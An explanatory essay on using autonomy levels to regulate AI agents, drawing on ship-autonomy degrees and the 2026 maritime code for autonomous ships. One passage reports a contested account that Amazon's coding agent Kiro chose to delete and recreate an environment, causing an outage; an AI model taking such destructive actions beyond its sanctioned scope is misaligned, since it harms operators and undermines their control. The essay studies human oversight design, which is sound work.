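# Autonomy levels as a tool for regulating AI agents: lessons from ships and cars

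## What an autonomy level is and how rules can use one

An autonomy level is a category that describes how people and a machine divide a task. Engineers have used such levels since the 1970s, and the best known today are the six that SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines for driving automation. Many proposals would sort AI agents in the same way and attach legal duties, or liability for harm, to each level.

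Suppose a company tells a regulator that its AI agent is "supervised" or "human-gated". The regulator has to decide how much risk remains and what to require of the company. If each term referred to one known arrangement, a short form could replace a long technical inspection, but at present each term refers to several.

### Agents, supervision and approval

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, with limited human direction. If a user asks why a website is slow, a chatbot lists likely causes, whereas an agent reads the server logs, finds the process using too much memory and restarts it.

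Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI stresses that agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. An agent that asks permission before every step fits Anthropic's definition easily but OpenAI's only loosely. A checklist is more practical, such as the one used in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products. To be included, a product had to be able to, among other things, reliably make three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and change things on a computer as well as read them.

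A supervised agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a person might watch on screen as an agent fills in an order form, and press stop if it picks the wrong address. A human-gated agent stops before specified actions and waits for a person's approval, so it could fill in the same form but not pay until the person approves. If the person leaves the room, the supervised agent carries on, while the gated agent still waits for approval before paying. Staufer and colleagues found both arrangements on the market. Five of the 30 products offered a "watch mode" for critical actions, and four browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

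Companies do not keep to these meanings. HiveMQ, which sells software for industrial data, lets customers put each of an agent's actions in one of three "lanes". According to its *Set Human Oversight*, an action in the "supervised" lane goes to a person for review, but if the person does not answer within five minutes, the agent by default acts as though they had agreed. In Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver*, which covers a service-desk agent, "supervised" means that a team member approves a plan at the start and the agent then works through the steps. In ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action*, it means that the agent needs a user's input or approval to run. None of the three companies requires anyone to watch the agent at work.

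Claims that an agent is "human-gated" need the same care. Azure SRE Agent, a product that diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud systems, has a "review" mode in which a person approves or denies what the agent proposes. But Microsoft explains that the approve and deny buttons appear only for changes to infrastructure. The agent sends emails and posts messages without asking, unless the customer adds separate controls. Whether "human-gated" is a fair description therefore depends on which actions worry the regulator, such as deleting a server or leaking a document.

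### Ranks and names

An ordinal scale ranks categories from less to more, as shirt sizes do, while a nominal scale only distinguishes them, as blood groups do. A rule that applies to "level 3 and above" makes sense only if the levels form an ordinal scale. The steps on an ordinal scale need not be equal, so we can't conclude that level 4 is twice as autonomous as level 2.

Human-gated is a more cautious arrangement than supervised when a person must approve everything the agent does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) ranks them this way. It gives an agent 1, for low risk, if it needs a person for every action, 2 if it acts while a person can intervene, and 3 if it has no real-time oversight. The ranking is less clear when only some actions need approval. Suppose one agent asks before each payment but sends emails freely, and another needs no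 approval but is watched all day by a person. It is hard to say which has more autonomy. In such cases the two terms name different arrangements, and ranking them in a rule would require a further judgement.

### From one scale to four

The ranking habit comes from work on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share the control of remote vehicles that search the seabed and handle objects there. An operator could move the mechanical arm by hand, or leave a routine such as unscrewing a nut to the computer. Many arrangements lie between manual control and full automation, and Sheridan and Verplank put them in order on a scale of ten levels. In the form that later writers usually quote, four of the levels are roughly these:

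- Level 1: the person makes every decision and takes every action, without help from the computer.
- Level 5: the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer chooses an action and gives the person a limited time to veto it before acting.
- Level 10: the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

If the human does not respond, a level 5 system does not act, but a level 6 system goes ahead. HiveMQ's "supervised" lane, with its five-minute default, is close to level 6. Its "controlled" lane, in which the agent runs the action only if someone explicitly approves, is close to level 5. The 1978 scale separates these two cases, but a company can easily lose the distinction by writing "a human reviews the agent's actions" on a form.

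The order is less convincing at levels 7, 8 and 9. The computer acts by itself at all three, and they differ only in whether it always informs the person afterwards, informs them on request, or informs them when it decides to, so they rank reporting more than control. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

In the same year, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) split the single scale into four, one for each function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function is rated from low to high.

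An agent that handles invoices might have a different level of autonomy for each of four functions. It collects every invoice from the company's mail without asking anyone, so it rates high on acquiring information. It flags invoices that look wrong, but a clerk checks the flags, so it rates in the middle on analysis. For each disputed invoice it offers the clerk a few options without recommending one, so it rates low on deciding. The clerk then enters the payment on the bank's website by hand, so the agent has no part in acting. A single number for this system would be a compromise among the four levels, and the same number could describe an agent that relies on a clerk to supply the invoices but then pays suppliers without asking, which a regulator would want to treat very differently.

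Azure SRE Agent shows the effect in a real product. In review mode, it gathers data and diagnoses the fault by itself, then proposes one repair and carries it out once a person approves. In autonomous mode, it gathers data and diagnoses the fault in the same way but decides on the repair without a person. The rating for deciding varies even within review mode, since a person must approve restarts but the agent can send emails without approval.

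Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In a later exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Regulators have reason for caution too, since they would be using the model for a purpose even further from its original one.

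### Four uses in regulation

The most modest use of levels is to give engineers and officials a shared vocabulary. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard for human factors, includes a list of levels of automation from high to low. If two people using such a list disagree about whether a system is at level 6 or level 7, the disagreement usually only leads to more discussion.

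An agent's autonomy level matters more once it triggers duties. In Liu and colleagues' framework, which companies apply to their own agents, the highest autonomy level puts an agent in the high-risk tier regardless of its other scores, and that tier calls for controls such as third-party validation. A statute could work the same way, but it would need to define levels more precisely than a vocabulary does, because a company whose agent is near a boundary benefits from arguing for the lower level.

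A level can also allocate liability. A legislature might make the user liable for harm from a human-gated agent and the developer liable for harm from a fully autonomous one. An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 illustrates the disputes that could follow. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times account in which engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and Kiro determined that it needed to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon rejected that account, blamed misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool could have run into the same issue. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon called this "a user access control issue, not an AI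 autonomy issue". Even if Amazon is right about the cause, a court deciding who is liable would want to know what the agent was free to do at the time, as well as its default settings.

The public encounters autonomy levels as product names and settings. Users mostly need a label to show what they still have to do. Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Agent uses one chat window for everything from answering questions to acting on websites, so users may not foresee when a request will have real consequences. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 experiment by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. A scale that engineers find precise could still fail to help such users.

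### Five questions for every case

Several fields have already tried autonomy levels. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, defined four degrees of ship autonomy, and other scales cover driving and military robots. Five questions can be used to compare these scales with one another and with the proposals for AI agents.

1. What does the label measure? It might be what the machine can do, what its owner allows it to do, how closely people watch it, or how much harm it could cause. *ARC* (2026), a compliance scheme for robots that happens to share its initials with the framework of Liu and colleagues, gives the example of a system that is able to administer medication. Ability alone does not authorise it to do so in a clinic. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) keeps two scales for this reason, and an agent's capability level informs its allowed autonomy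 level without determining it. Risk is different again. Liu and colleagues score twelve dimensions, of which autonomy is one and the reversibility of the agent's actions another. Yet a top score on any single dimension is enough for their high-risk tier, so an agent that does nothing but read public weather data would land there if nobody oversaw it.

2. Does one value hold for the whole system, and over time? HiveMQ's own example is a factory agent that logs observations freely, adjusts thresholds in the supervised lane, and stops the production line only with approval. Customers can also set a rule that moves an action to a stricter lane when the model's reported confidence drops below, say, 95%, so the level may change from one cycle to the next. Microsoft advises customers to start in review mode, observe for two to four weeks, and then switch the tasks they consistently approve to autonomous.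 A label that was accurate when a regulator saw it could be out of date a month later. Groups of agents add a further complication. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents, and it is not obvious what level such a group has when its members differ. Liu and colleagues give the whole group the highest risk tier found among its members.

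3. What legal consequence follows from it? If there is none, a loose definition does little damage. If a fine or a claim for compensation depends on the level, the definition has to survive readers with money at stake. Sometimes a rule can do its work without asking about the level at all. Atlassian warns customers that its autonomous mode is unsuitable for automated decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect on individuals", a phrase that echoes European data protection law. The test there is what the decision does to a person.

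4. Can the human do what the level assumes? Every level short of full autonomy leaves somebody with a job. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them, and yet expect the same operator to take over in abnormal conditions. Approval has its own difficulties. HiveMQ cautions that a constant stream of requests can reduce the attention each one receives, and that its controlled lane works only when someone responds. For agents that run overnight, one of its suggestions is a short time limit after which the agent goes ahead without approval, at least for actions that can tolerate it. And some products leave a watcher with little to do but watch: Staufer and colleagues found two browser agents that users could not easily interrupt or steer before the task was finished.

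5. Who assigns the level, and can they choose a convenient one? In the framework of Liu and colleagues, the person filling in the assessment picks the level. An Atlassian customer can change an agent's mode at any time. Nobody has to be dishonest for the result to lean one way. A product team that trusts its own reviewers will naturally choose "a person can intervene" over "no real-time oversight", and under Liu and colleagues' rules, if nothing else about the agent scores high, that choice decides whether it needs the strictest controls.

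## The four degrees of ship autonomy, 2018 to 2021

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) created its four degrees of ship autonomy for the narrow purpose of checking its own treaties, which assume that a ship has a crew on board. The treaties include rules on bridge alarms, operating equipment by hand, and the people who fight fires and secure cargo. In 2017 nine member states, including Norway, Japan and the United States, argued in their *Proposal for scoping exercise* that autonomous ships would need a regulatory framework. They asked the IMO to determine how much of the existing framework it would have to amend.

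The IMO calls such a vessel a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. For the review, it defined a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". This variation made the review difficult. For example, a ship with a good autopilot and a crew of twenty can easily comply with a rule that requires an officer to respond to an alarm on the bridge, but a ship with nobody on board cannot. Reviewers therefore needed a few standard kinds of ship to check each rule against.

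### The degrees and their caveats

The IMO (2018) announced a preliminary version of the degrees in May of that year. The wording in the circular that closed the exercise in 2021, MSC.1/Circ.1638, is slightly fuller:

- Degree One is a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board operate and control it. Some operations may be automated and at times unsupervised, but the seafarers are ready to take control.
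- Degree Two is a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board. People at another location control and operate it, and the seafarers can take over.
- Degree Three is a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board.
- Degree Four is a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system can make decisions and determine actions by itself.

The IMO added that the degrees are not a hierarchy and that a ship may operate at more than one of them during a single voyage.

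The first caveat makes the degrees a nominal scale, so they don't rank ships by automation even though they are numbered one to four. A ship that somebody steers by joystick from shore belongs in Degree Three, yet it may have less automation than a Degree One ship whose crew let a computer steer. A rule for "Degree Three and above" would therefore not pick out the more automated ships.

The second caveat reflects how a ship's autonomy can change during a trip. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth of SINTEF Ocean, a Norwegian research institute, described this variation in a paper for the *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Lee and Rødseth, 2018). In calm weather on the deep sea, a ship might be almost fully autonomous. In narrow waters with heavy traffic, the same ship might need a person to control it directly from shore. A single degree listed in the ship's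 papers would be wrong for part of the trip.

### How the review worked

Member states volunteered to review particular treaties and codes, which the IMO calls instruments. In the first step they sorted the provisions of each instrument into four categories, and they did this separately for each degree:

- A: the provision applies to MASS and prevents them from operating.
- B: the provision applies, does not prevent operation, and requires no action.
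- C: the provision applies and does not prevent operation, but it may need amendment or clarification, or may contain gaps.
- D: the provision has no application to MASS.

In the second step, reviewers chose the most appropriate remedy. Option I was to interpret the existing text, or to use any clause in it that lets a government accept an equivalent arrangement. Option II was to amend the instrument, option III was to write a new one, and option IV was to do none of these. They could combine the first three.

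Regulation III/17-1 of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, shows how the steps fit together. It requires every ship to have its own plans and procedures for recovering people from the water. In 2018 the IMO chose it as one of the provisions for testing the method. A reviewer might reason about it as follows.

On a Degree One ship the crew can carry out the recovery, so the provision goes in category B and needs no remedy. On a Degree Two ship the crew can still do the work, but the person in control is elsewhere, and the plan may have to specify who gives the order. That suggests category C, with an interpretation as the remedy. On a Degree Three ship nobody is aboard to carry out the recovery, so a strict reviewer would choose category A. A more lenient reviewer would choose category C and identify a gap that remotely operated rescue equipment might fill. Either way, the remedy is probably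 an amendment or a new instrument.

For Degree Four, the reviewer needs to know whether anyone is on board, which the definition doesn't specify. If there is a crew, the answer resembles the one for Degree One. If there isn't, it resembles the one for Degree Three, except that there may be no remote operator to notice the person in the water.

### What the reviewers assumed

The volunteers filled such gaps themselves. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), which represents the bodies that set technical standards for ships and inspect them, noted in its 2021 comments to the IMO that various member states had developed their own assumptions and interpretations to help with the work.

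The circular lists these assumptions in a table, instrument by instrument. For some instruments, reviewers took Degree Four to mean that there was no crew on board, and for others that people supervised the ship remotely. Adding up the results across treaties is therefore risky, because a count of the provisions that "prevent Degree Four" would combine results for different kinds of ship.

The IMO knew about the problem. According to its *Report of the Working Group* (2021), delegates reviewed the list of assumptions and added a clarification that these were for this exercise only.

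Readers outside the IMO offered further interpretations. In *Learning to Swim*, Ugé and Hochgeschurz, researchers at Fraunhofer institutes in Germany, describe a Degree Four ship as one with no crew on board and no remote centre in control. That is a reasonable reading of "fully autonomous", but it is narrower than the IMO's text and excludes the remotely supervised ships that some of the IMO's own reviewers placed in Degree Four.

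### Two questions in one number

The disagreement arises because the IMO defined each degree by both who controls the ship and where people are.

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Seafarers on board |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers, with some automation | Yes |
| Two | People at another location | Yes, able to take over |
| Three | People at another location | No |
| Four | The ship's operating system | Not specified |

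A ship can be controlled by people on board, by people elsewhere, or by the system, and it can have a crew on board or not, which makes six combinations. One is impossible, since a crew can't control a ship from on board if it isn't there. The four degrees therefore have to cover five kinds of ship, and Degree Four includes self-directing ships both with and without a crew. Treating remote supervision without control as a separate category would divide the ships further.

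A single degree also covers a whole ship, but ships are usually automated one function at a time. *At least as safe as manned shipping* gives the example of dynamic positioning, in which a computer holds a ship in place and an operator deals with errors, such as a faulty sensor. The same ship may have quite different arrangements for its engine, cargo and fire protection.

### The criticism that autonomy has no degrees

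Some critics would separate the two questions and keep the scale. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, go further and argue that autonomy is either present or absent. They call a process on a ship autonomous when people can trust the automation to control it under certain conditions without human help.

Their example is an autopilot. If an officer knows that there will be nothing to hit for long enough, the officer can leave the autopilot alone, and it is autonomous. In waters with obstacles, the officer has to keep judging whether it is still safe, so the same autopilot is only automatic. Connecting it to a radar that alerts the officer well before any danger makes it autonomous in those waters too. The autopilot steers the same way in all three cases, so whether it is autonomous depends on whether somebody has to watch it.

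Rødseth and Wennersberg conclude that the location of the crew should not be part of the definition. Being on board or on shore affects how fast a person can respond, and they handle this with two quantities. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the time an operator needs to understand the situation and take control safely. The minimum deadline, T_DL, is the time for which the automation can look ahead and reliably predict that it will not need the operator. Autonomous operation is safe only if

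T_DL > T_MR.

Based on studies of driving and ship control, they think an operator in a remote control centre would very likely respond in under a minute. For a crew asleep at night with no backup on shore, they suggest a response time such as 20 minutes. The automation would then have to detect trouble 20 minutes ahead, which may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar.

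This gives three modes in place of the IMO's degrees. In "operator exclusive" mode, a person is in control and has to be able to act immediately. In "operator assisted" mode, the automation can steer but can't predict how long it can continue, so a person must pay continuous attention. In "constrained autonomous" mode, the automation is in control and will alert the operator in time. The modes are the same whether the operator is on the bridge or on shore.

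They leave out full autonomy because they consider it unlikely for ships. Somebody has to give a ship its task, and may change it during the voyage. The law will still require a captain somewhere with some control. Ships are also expensive, and if an owner is already paying for a control centre, it is usually cheaper to have its staff handle the hardest situations than to automate them. If this is right, one of the IMO's four degrees describes a kind of ship that hardly anyone will build.

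The claim that autonomy is binary is less radical than it sounds, because the three modes are easy to rank by how much attention they require from a person, and someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to trust the automation. Rødseth and Wennersberg concede that readers may find nothing fundamentally new in their definitions. The timing condition seems more useful to a regulator. An inspector can measure how long an officer takes to reach the bridge and test how early the alarm sounds, but has no similar test for whether a ship is "fully autonomous".

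### One ship in two schemes

SINTEF researchers also proposed a less drastic alternative that keeps levels but derives them from two separate measurements. *Levels of autonomy for ships* (Rødseth, 2022) sets out a matrix with the degree of automation on one axis and the degree of human control on the other. It then uses the matrix to define a set of practical levels, based on how an owner is likely to organise the crew on the ship and on land.

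B ZERO, the German research project that Ugé and Hochgeschurz worked on, is a good test of both approaches. The project aims for a ship whose crew stays on board but can leave the bridge unattended for eight hours while an automated officer of the watch navigates. If the system reaches the limits of its design, it calls a human officer.

Under the IMO's scheme, B ZERO fits both Degree One and Degree Four. As in Degree One, seafarers on board are ready to take control, and that degree allows some operations to go unsupervised at times. But eight hours of navigation is a lot to describe as "some operations", and during that time the system makes decisions and determines actions by itself, as in Degree Four. Degrees Two and Three don't apply, because nobody controls the ship from elsewhere.

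The matrix has separate entries for the automation and the crew. During the unattended watch, the automation operates under constrained autonomy and the human control is an officer on call. If the wind reaches force 8, the officer must take over the watch immediately, which changes the ship's position in the matrix. If another vessel comes too close, the system calls the officer and suggests manoeuvres. The officer can pick one and leave the system in control, or take over.

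The project's preliminary limits also show why response time matters. When B ZERO has to give way to another ship, the system calls the officer if the two are due to pass within 1.5 nautical miles of each other in 12 minutes or less. An officer who needs five minutes to reach the bridge and grasp the situation would have some time left to act. One who needs 20 minutes, as in Rødseth and Wennersberg's example of a sleeping crew, would arrive after the ships had passed or collided, but the IMO's degree would be the same in both cases.

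Adding dimensions to a scheme does not always improve it. Ugé and Hochgeschurz propose to score a ship on factors such as wave height, visibility and speed, plot the scores on a spider chart (a diagram with one axis per factor, all starting from the centre), and convert the area of the shape into one of five categories. With four or more axes, however, the area depends on how the designer orders them, so a shipowner could try to change a ship's category by rearranging the axes. For example, scores of 4, 4, 1 and 1 enclose an area of 12.5 if the two high scores are neighbours, but only 8 if they are opposite each other.

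The industry also had its own scales. Lloyd's Register, a classification society, uses seven autonomy levels, numbered from 0 to 6, while its competitor DNV has five for navigation functions. According to a comparison by EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, Bureau Veritas has separate scales for automation and control, which the SINTEF matrix also keeps apart. The commission that regulates shipping on the Rhine modelled its six levels on those for cars. The meaning of a "level 4" ship therefore depended on the scale being used. Rødseth argued in 2018 that this was to be expected, since people design scales for different purposes, and that no single scale was likely to serve them all.

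### What the degrees achieved

Despite these faults, the degrees did the job the IMO made them for. They gave dozens of countries a common set of headings for reviewing a very large body of rules, including SOLAS and the codes under it, the collision regulations, and the treaties on load lines, training, and search and rescue. Because everyone had to ask what would happen to a rule if control moved to shore or the crew left, they found the same gaps in one treaty after another.

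The IMO (2021) gave high priority to three of the reviewers' findings. First, the meanings of "master", "crew" and "responsible person" were unclear, particularly in Degrees Three and Four. Second, the treaties had no requirements for the remote control centre. Third, nobody had decided whether a remote operator is a seafarer, which could determine whether the rules on seafarers' training and certificates apply to someone who never goes to sea. None of these findings depended on an exact boundary between the degrees. Reviewers only had to imagine a ship operated from elsewhere, which Degrees Two and Three prompted them to do.

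The exercise had gaps, not all of which were caused by the degrees. The working group noticed at the end that nobody had analysed the chapter on watchkeeping in the convention on seafarers' training, an obvious place to find rules that assume a person on the bridge. Finland pointed out that the exercise might also have missed the use of data and artificial intelligence, methods for verifying and certifying systems, and accountability. A review that starts from existing provisions tends to miss subjects that no provision covers yet.

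The degrees could be this loose because they were used to sort paragraphs of treaties. No ship needed a degree to sail, and no shipowner gained or lost anything by them. The looseness matters more when the terms are used in other documents. The marine insurer West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* reports that shipowners are now sometimes asked in declarations to state a vessel's "degree of autonomy", and that this creates uncertainty for conventionally operated ships. Most modern bridges have some decision support, so an ordinary cargo ship fits the description of Degree One fairly well, but its owner may reasonably doubt that it is an autonomous ship.

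The working group preferred a single new goal-based instrument to a long series of amendments. A goal-based rule sets the required result and lets the applicant show how a design achieves it. Haikkola (2021) reported in *IMO Maritime Safety Committee Gives New Guidance for Vessel Autonomy* that the Maritime Safety Committee accepted this approach by consensus. It led to the MASS Code of 2026.

In 2021 the IMO expected the new instrument to suit all four degrees, but it did not assume the degrees would stay the same. IACS had already recommended that the IMO re-evaluate them with a focus on functions, and write requirements for each function in which an automated system replaces a human or a remote operator replaces someone on board. IACS also wanted any definition of autonomy to start with how people and machines share four phases of a task, which are close to the four functions that Parasuraman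 and colleagues rate separately. The working group agreed that most terminology could develop alongside the requirements, but that "degree of autonomy" and "MASS" should be defined first. The circular therefore called for the IMO to re-evaluate the degrees based on what the reviewers had learned from using them.

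## The 2026 code for autonomous ships, which certifies functions

In May 2026 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. Governments have been able to apply it to cargo ships since 1 July 2026. A ship that follows the Code receives a certificate with a record that lists its functions, such as avoiding collisions and controlling the engine, and who performs and supervises each one. The certificate does not assign the ship a degree of autonomy, and the four degrees do not appear in the Code.

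The only trace of the degrees of autonomy is in the definition of a MASS, which is still a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". According to the preamble, a ship is a MASS only if it has autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces functions the crew on board would otherwise perform, so more automation alone is not enough. Even then, the Code applies only if the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The owner of an ordinary cargo ship with some decision support on the bridge, who might have had to declare "Degree One", can therefore usually ignore the Code.

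The Code is not binding, so its provisions use "should" where a treaty would use "shall". But a flag state that applies it issues the certificate only after a survey confirms that the ship complies.

### How modes replaced degrees

The law firm Haynes Boone's account of the negotiations, *Slow steaming to a mandatory international MASS code*, reports that when drafting began, the drafting group was already due to consider, if it had time, whether to amend the four degrees.

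The new vocabulary dates from the Committee's June 2023 session. According to IACS's *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)*, the Committee agreed on several working terms, including "concept of operations", "operational envelope" and "modes of operation". It also decided that a master is always responsible for a ship "irrespective of mode of operation", as Batista reports in *Non-Mandatory MASS Code Development*, a presentation by the IMO secretariat.

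Neither IACS nor Batista gives a reason for the change. The drafters most likely made it because they wanted to write requirements for each function, as IACS had recommended in 2021, and a degree describes a whole ship. A mode of operation also separates two things that the degrees combined: whether a function runs autonomously or remotely, and whether people are on board.

The Code also follows IACS in dividing a task into phases. It defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying it out. Parasuraman and colleagues rate these phases, but the Code only requires the owner to describe who or what performs them.

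### A rule that fits ships with and without a crew

The third part of the Code is goal-based. Each of its nine chapters covers one area, such as navigation or fire protection, and states a goal followed by functional requirements. Many requirements come with "expected performances", which are more specific results that a designer can demonstrate. With the flag state's agreement, an owner can skip a chapter if the ship has no autonomous or remote functions in that area.

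The chapter on search and rescue covers recovering people from the water, which had been awkward to classify under the four degrees. The Code requires a plan that enables the master to help people in distress. Rescue equipment must be safe to use with or without a crew present, and the people rescued must have somewhere safe to stay and a way to communicate with the shore. A designer might provide a ladder that a swimmer can climb unaided and a heated cabin with a telephone. The same requirements apply to a ship with a crew of twenty and a ship with no crew, so the flag state does not have to classify the ship before applying them.

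### What happens when conditions change

The owner of a small container ship might want a certificate under the Code for a coastal route between two neighbouring countries. Nobody would be on board during the coastal passage, but a master and two crew members would come aboard from a pilot boat before each port.

The owner begins by writing a concept of operations. This document describes the ship, its route, which functions will be autonomous or remote, who is involved and where they work. The flag state bases every later assessment on it.

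The concept of operations includes the operational envelope, which sets out what the whole ship can do and its limits, which might concern wind, waves, network coverage or traffic. One example in the Code's template is a limit of "X" ships within six nautical miles. The envelope also covers the division of tasks between people and systems, so a ship whose shore centre is short of staff could be outside its envelope even in perfect weather.

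Each autonomous or remote function also has its own operational design domain, the conditions in which that function works as intended. The container ship's collision-avoidance system relies partly on cameras, so its domain might require visibility of at least two nautical miles. The system must be able to detect whether it is inside its domain.

Suppose fog reduces visibility to half a mile, which puts the collision-avoidance system outside its domain. As the owner planned, a remote operator takes over the steering by radar, which the envelope permits at low speed. The ship as a whole is still within its envelope, so the Code treats the situation as a degraded state and the voyage can continue.

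If the link to the shore then fails, neither the software nor the operator can steer the ship under the approved conditions, so the ship has left its envelope and must enter a fallback state that the owner defined in advance. It might stop and drop anchor, which is one reason the Code requires anchoring gear that works remotely or autonomously in such a state. Stopping could be dangerous in a busy shipping lane, so the risk assessment may show that the ship needs more than one fallback.

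If the anchor drags and the ship drifts towards rocks, the fallback has failed too. The owner then activates a contingency plan, such as calling a tug.

If the envelope and the domains were a single set of limits, the owner would have to either stop the ship whenever fog blinded any camera or set limits loose enough to let the software steer in fog.

### Approval and re-approval

The flag state also needs a risk assessment showing that the ship meets the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The owner may assess the whole ship or one function at a time, but an owner who assesses functions one at a time must consider how each affects the others. For example, the remote operator who steers the container ship in fog may also have to fight a fire. The assessment must also cover events that could affect several systems at once, such as a power failure that shuts down both the radar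 and the shore link.

Approval has five steps, which can overlap:

1. The owner submits a preliminary design, including the concept of operations and a first risk assessment.
2. For preliminary approval, the owner adds a fuller risk assessment, a list of deviations from existing rules, a test plan, and a summary of who does what in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. The summary must be detailed enough for the flag state to evaluate the operators' expected workload.
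3. The owner tests the systems and the ship. Simulation can help, but it cannot replace full-scale tests. The ship may operate during this step on a provisional certificate, in an area and for a period that the flag state specifies.
4. The flag state checks the results against the agreed criteria and gives final approval.
5. The ship operates, with annual surveys.

The owner must re-evaluate the concept of operations after any change to hardware, software, operations or management, whether on the ship or ashore. If the concept itself changes, the owner must repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. In the Code's example, the operators at a shore centre have approval to control one ship. If the centre takes on a second, the flag state may need to review that approval. Although the first ship has not changed, its operators now have less attention to give it.

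The container ship can still change modes mid-voyage, but only under the procedures and criteria already in its concept of operations. This is much stricter than Atlassian's approach, which lets customers change its AI agent's mode at will.

### The certificate for one ship

A record attached to the certificate contains a table of functions for each phase of the voyage. For three of the container ship's functions, it might look like this:

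| Voyage phase | Function | Mode | Who performs it, and where | Who supervises it, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal passage, nobody on board | Collision avoidance | Autonomous | Navigation software, on board | Remote operator, shore centre |
| | Engine control | Autonomous | Engine software, on board | Separate monitoring software, on board |
| | Firefighting | Remote | Remote operator, shore centre | Master, shore centre |
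| Port approach, master and two crew on board | Collision avoidance | Autonomous | Navigation software, on board | Master, on the bridge |
| | Engine control | Remote | Remote engineer, shore centre | Master, on the bridge |
| | Firefighting | Remote | Remote operator, shore centre | Crew member, on board |

Two of the functions change between the phases. Manoeuvring in port involves starting extra generators and thrusters, so an engineer ashore takes over the engine. The remote operator is still responsible for firefighting, but a crew member must now confirm that a compartment is empty before the operator fills it with gas.

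The last column includes software because the Code allows either a person or software to supervise a function. "Supervised" would therefore be as ambiguous for ships as it is for AI agents if the owner did not have to state who or what the supervisor is.

Under the old scheme, collision avoidance and engine control on the coastal passage suggest Degree Four, a fully autonomous ship. Firefighting on that passage suggests Degree Three, a remotely controlled ship with no crew. In port, engine control and firefighting suggest Degree Two, remote control with a crew on board. Collision avoidance in port could be Degree One or Degree Four, depending on how much weight the master's presence on the bridge carries.

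The IMO allowed a ship to have several degrees during a voyage, so the owner might have declared "Four, then Two". The table shows that the ship depends on the shore even during the passage, though an inspector who read "Degree Four" could reasonably have concluded that it did not. If the link fails at sea, the software can still avoid other ships, but nobody can start the fire extinguishers. If it fails in port, the engine has no operator. With the table, the inspector knows to ask whether the extinguishers can start automatically and whether the master can control the engine from the bridge.

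"Degree Two" would also be misleading, because a harbour pilot who saw it might expect someone ashore to be steering, when the software is steering and the master is watching it.

The table has no column for how quickly a supervisor must respond or how many other ships the remote operator is watching. The Code requires operators to have "ample time" to understand a situation before they take control, but it does not specify how much. Two ships with identical tables could therefore differ in whether the automation warns the operator early enough, which Rødseth and Wennersberg consider decisive. The flag state would have to look for this in the concept of operations and the test results.

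### The people who must be ready to take over

The Code fills two gaps that the 2021 review found, concerning the master and remote control centres. Every ship has a human master, who may work from the shore only while nobody is on board. The container ship will therefore usually have two masters on one voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. A shore centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The Code does not settle whether remote operators are seafarers, but it requires them to meet at least the qualification standards in the seafarers' training convention.

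Paragraph 8.7.2 requires the crew and remote operators who manage the ship to "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions. Paragraph 8.7.3 adds that the master must have the means to intervene when necessary, in any mode of operation.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, works from an advanced draft of the Code. She argues that its requirements for human oversight and control seem to contradict the definition of autonomous operation, under which a system operates without human intervention. She therefore questions whether any function can be completely autonomous in practice. The rules on minimum manning, which she takes to require personnel on board, add to her doubts.

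The best reply is that the definition is narrower than this suggests. In the adopted text, a process is autonomous if its designers have built and verified it to determine its own actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". This definition describes what equipment can do, whereas section 8.7 covers people's duties. The container ship's software can steer for six hours without help while an operator ashore remains ready in case of fog. The text also answers the point about manning, because the owner can fill the required positions with remote operators.

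The meaning of "always prepared" is less clear. If operators must watch continuously, an autonomous function saves little of their attention, and Friedman is right in practice. But paragraph 8.7.4 requires that they have ample time and information to understand the situation before they assume responsibility, which would hardly be necessary if they were already watching. This supports a looser reading, under which an officer on call, as in the B ZERO project, could be prepared enough. Flag states will have to choose between the readings and may choose differently. Under either reading, people must take over after long quiet periods, which drivers of automated cars have often found difficult.

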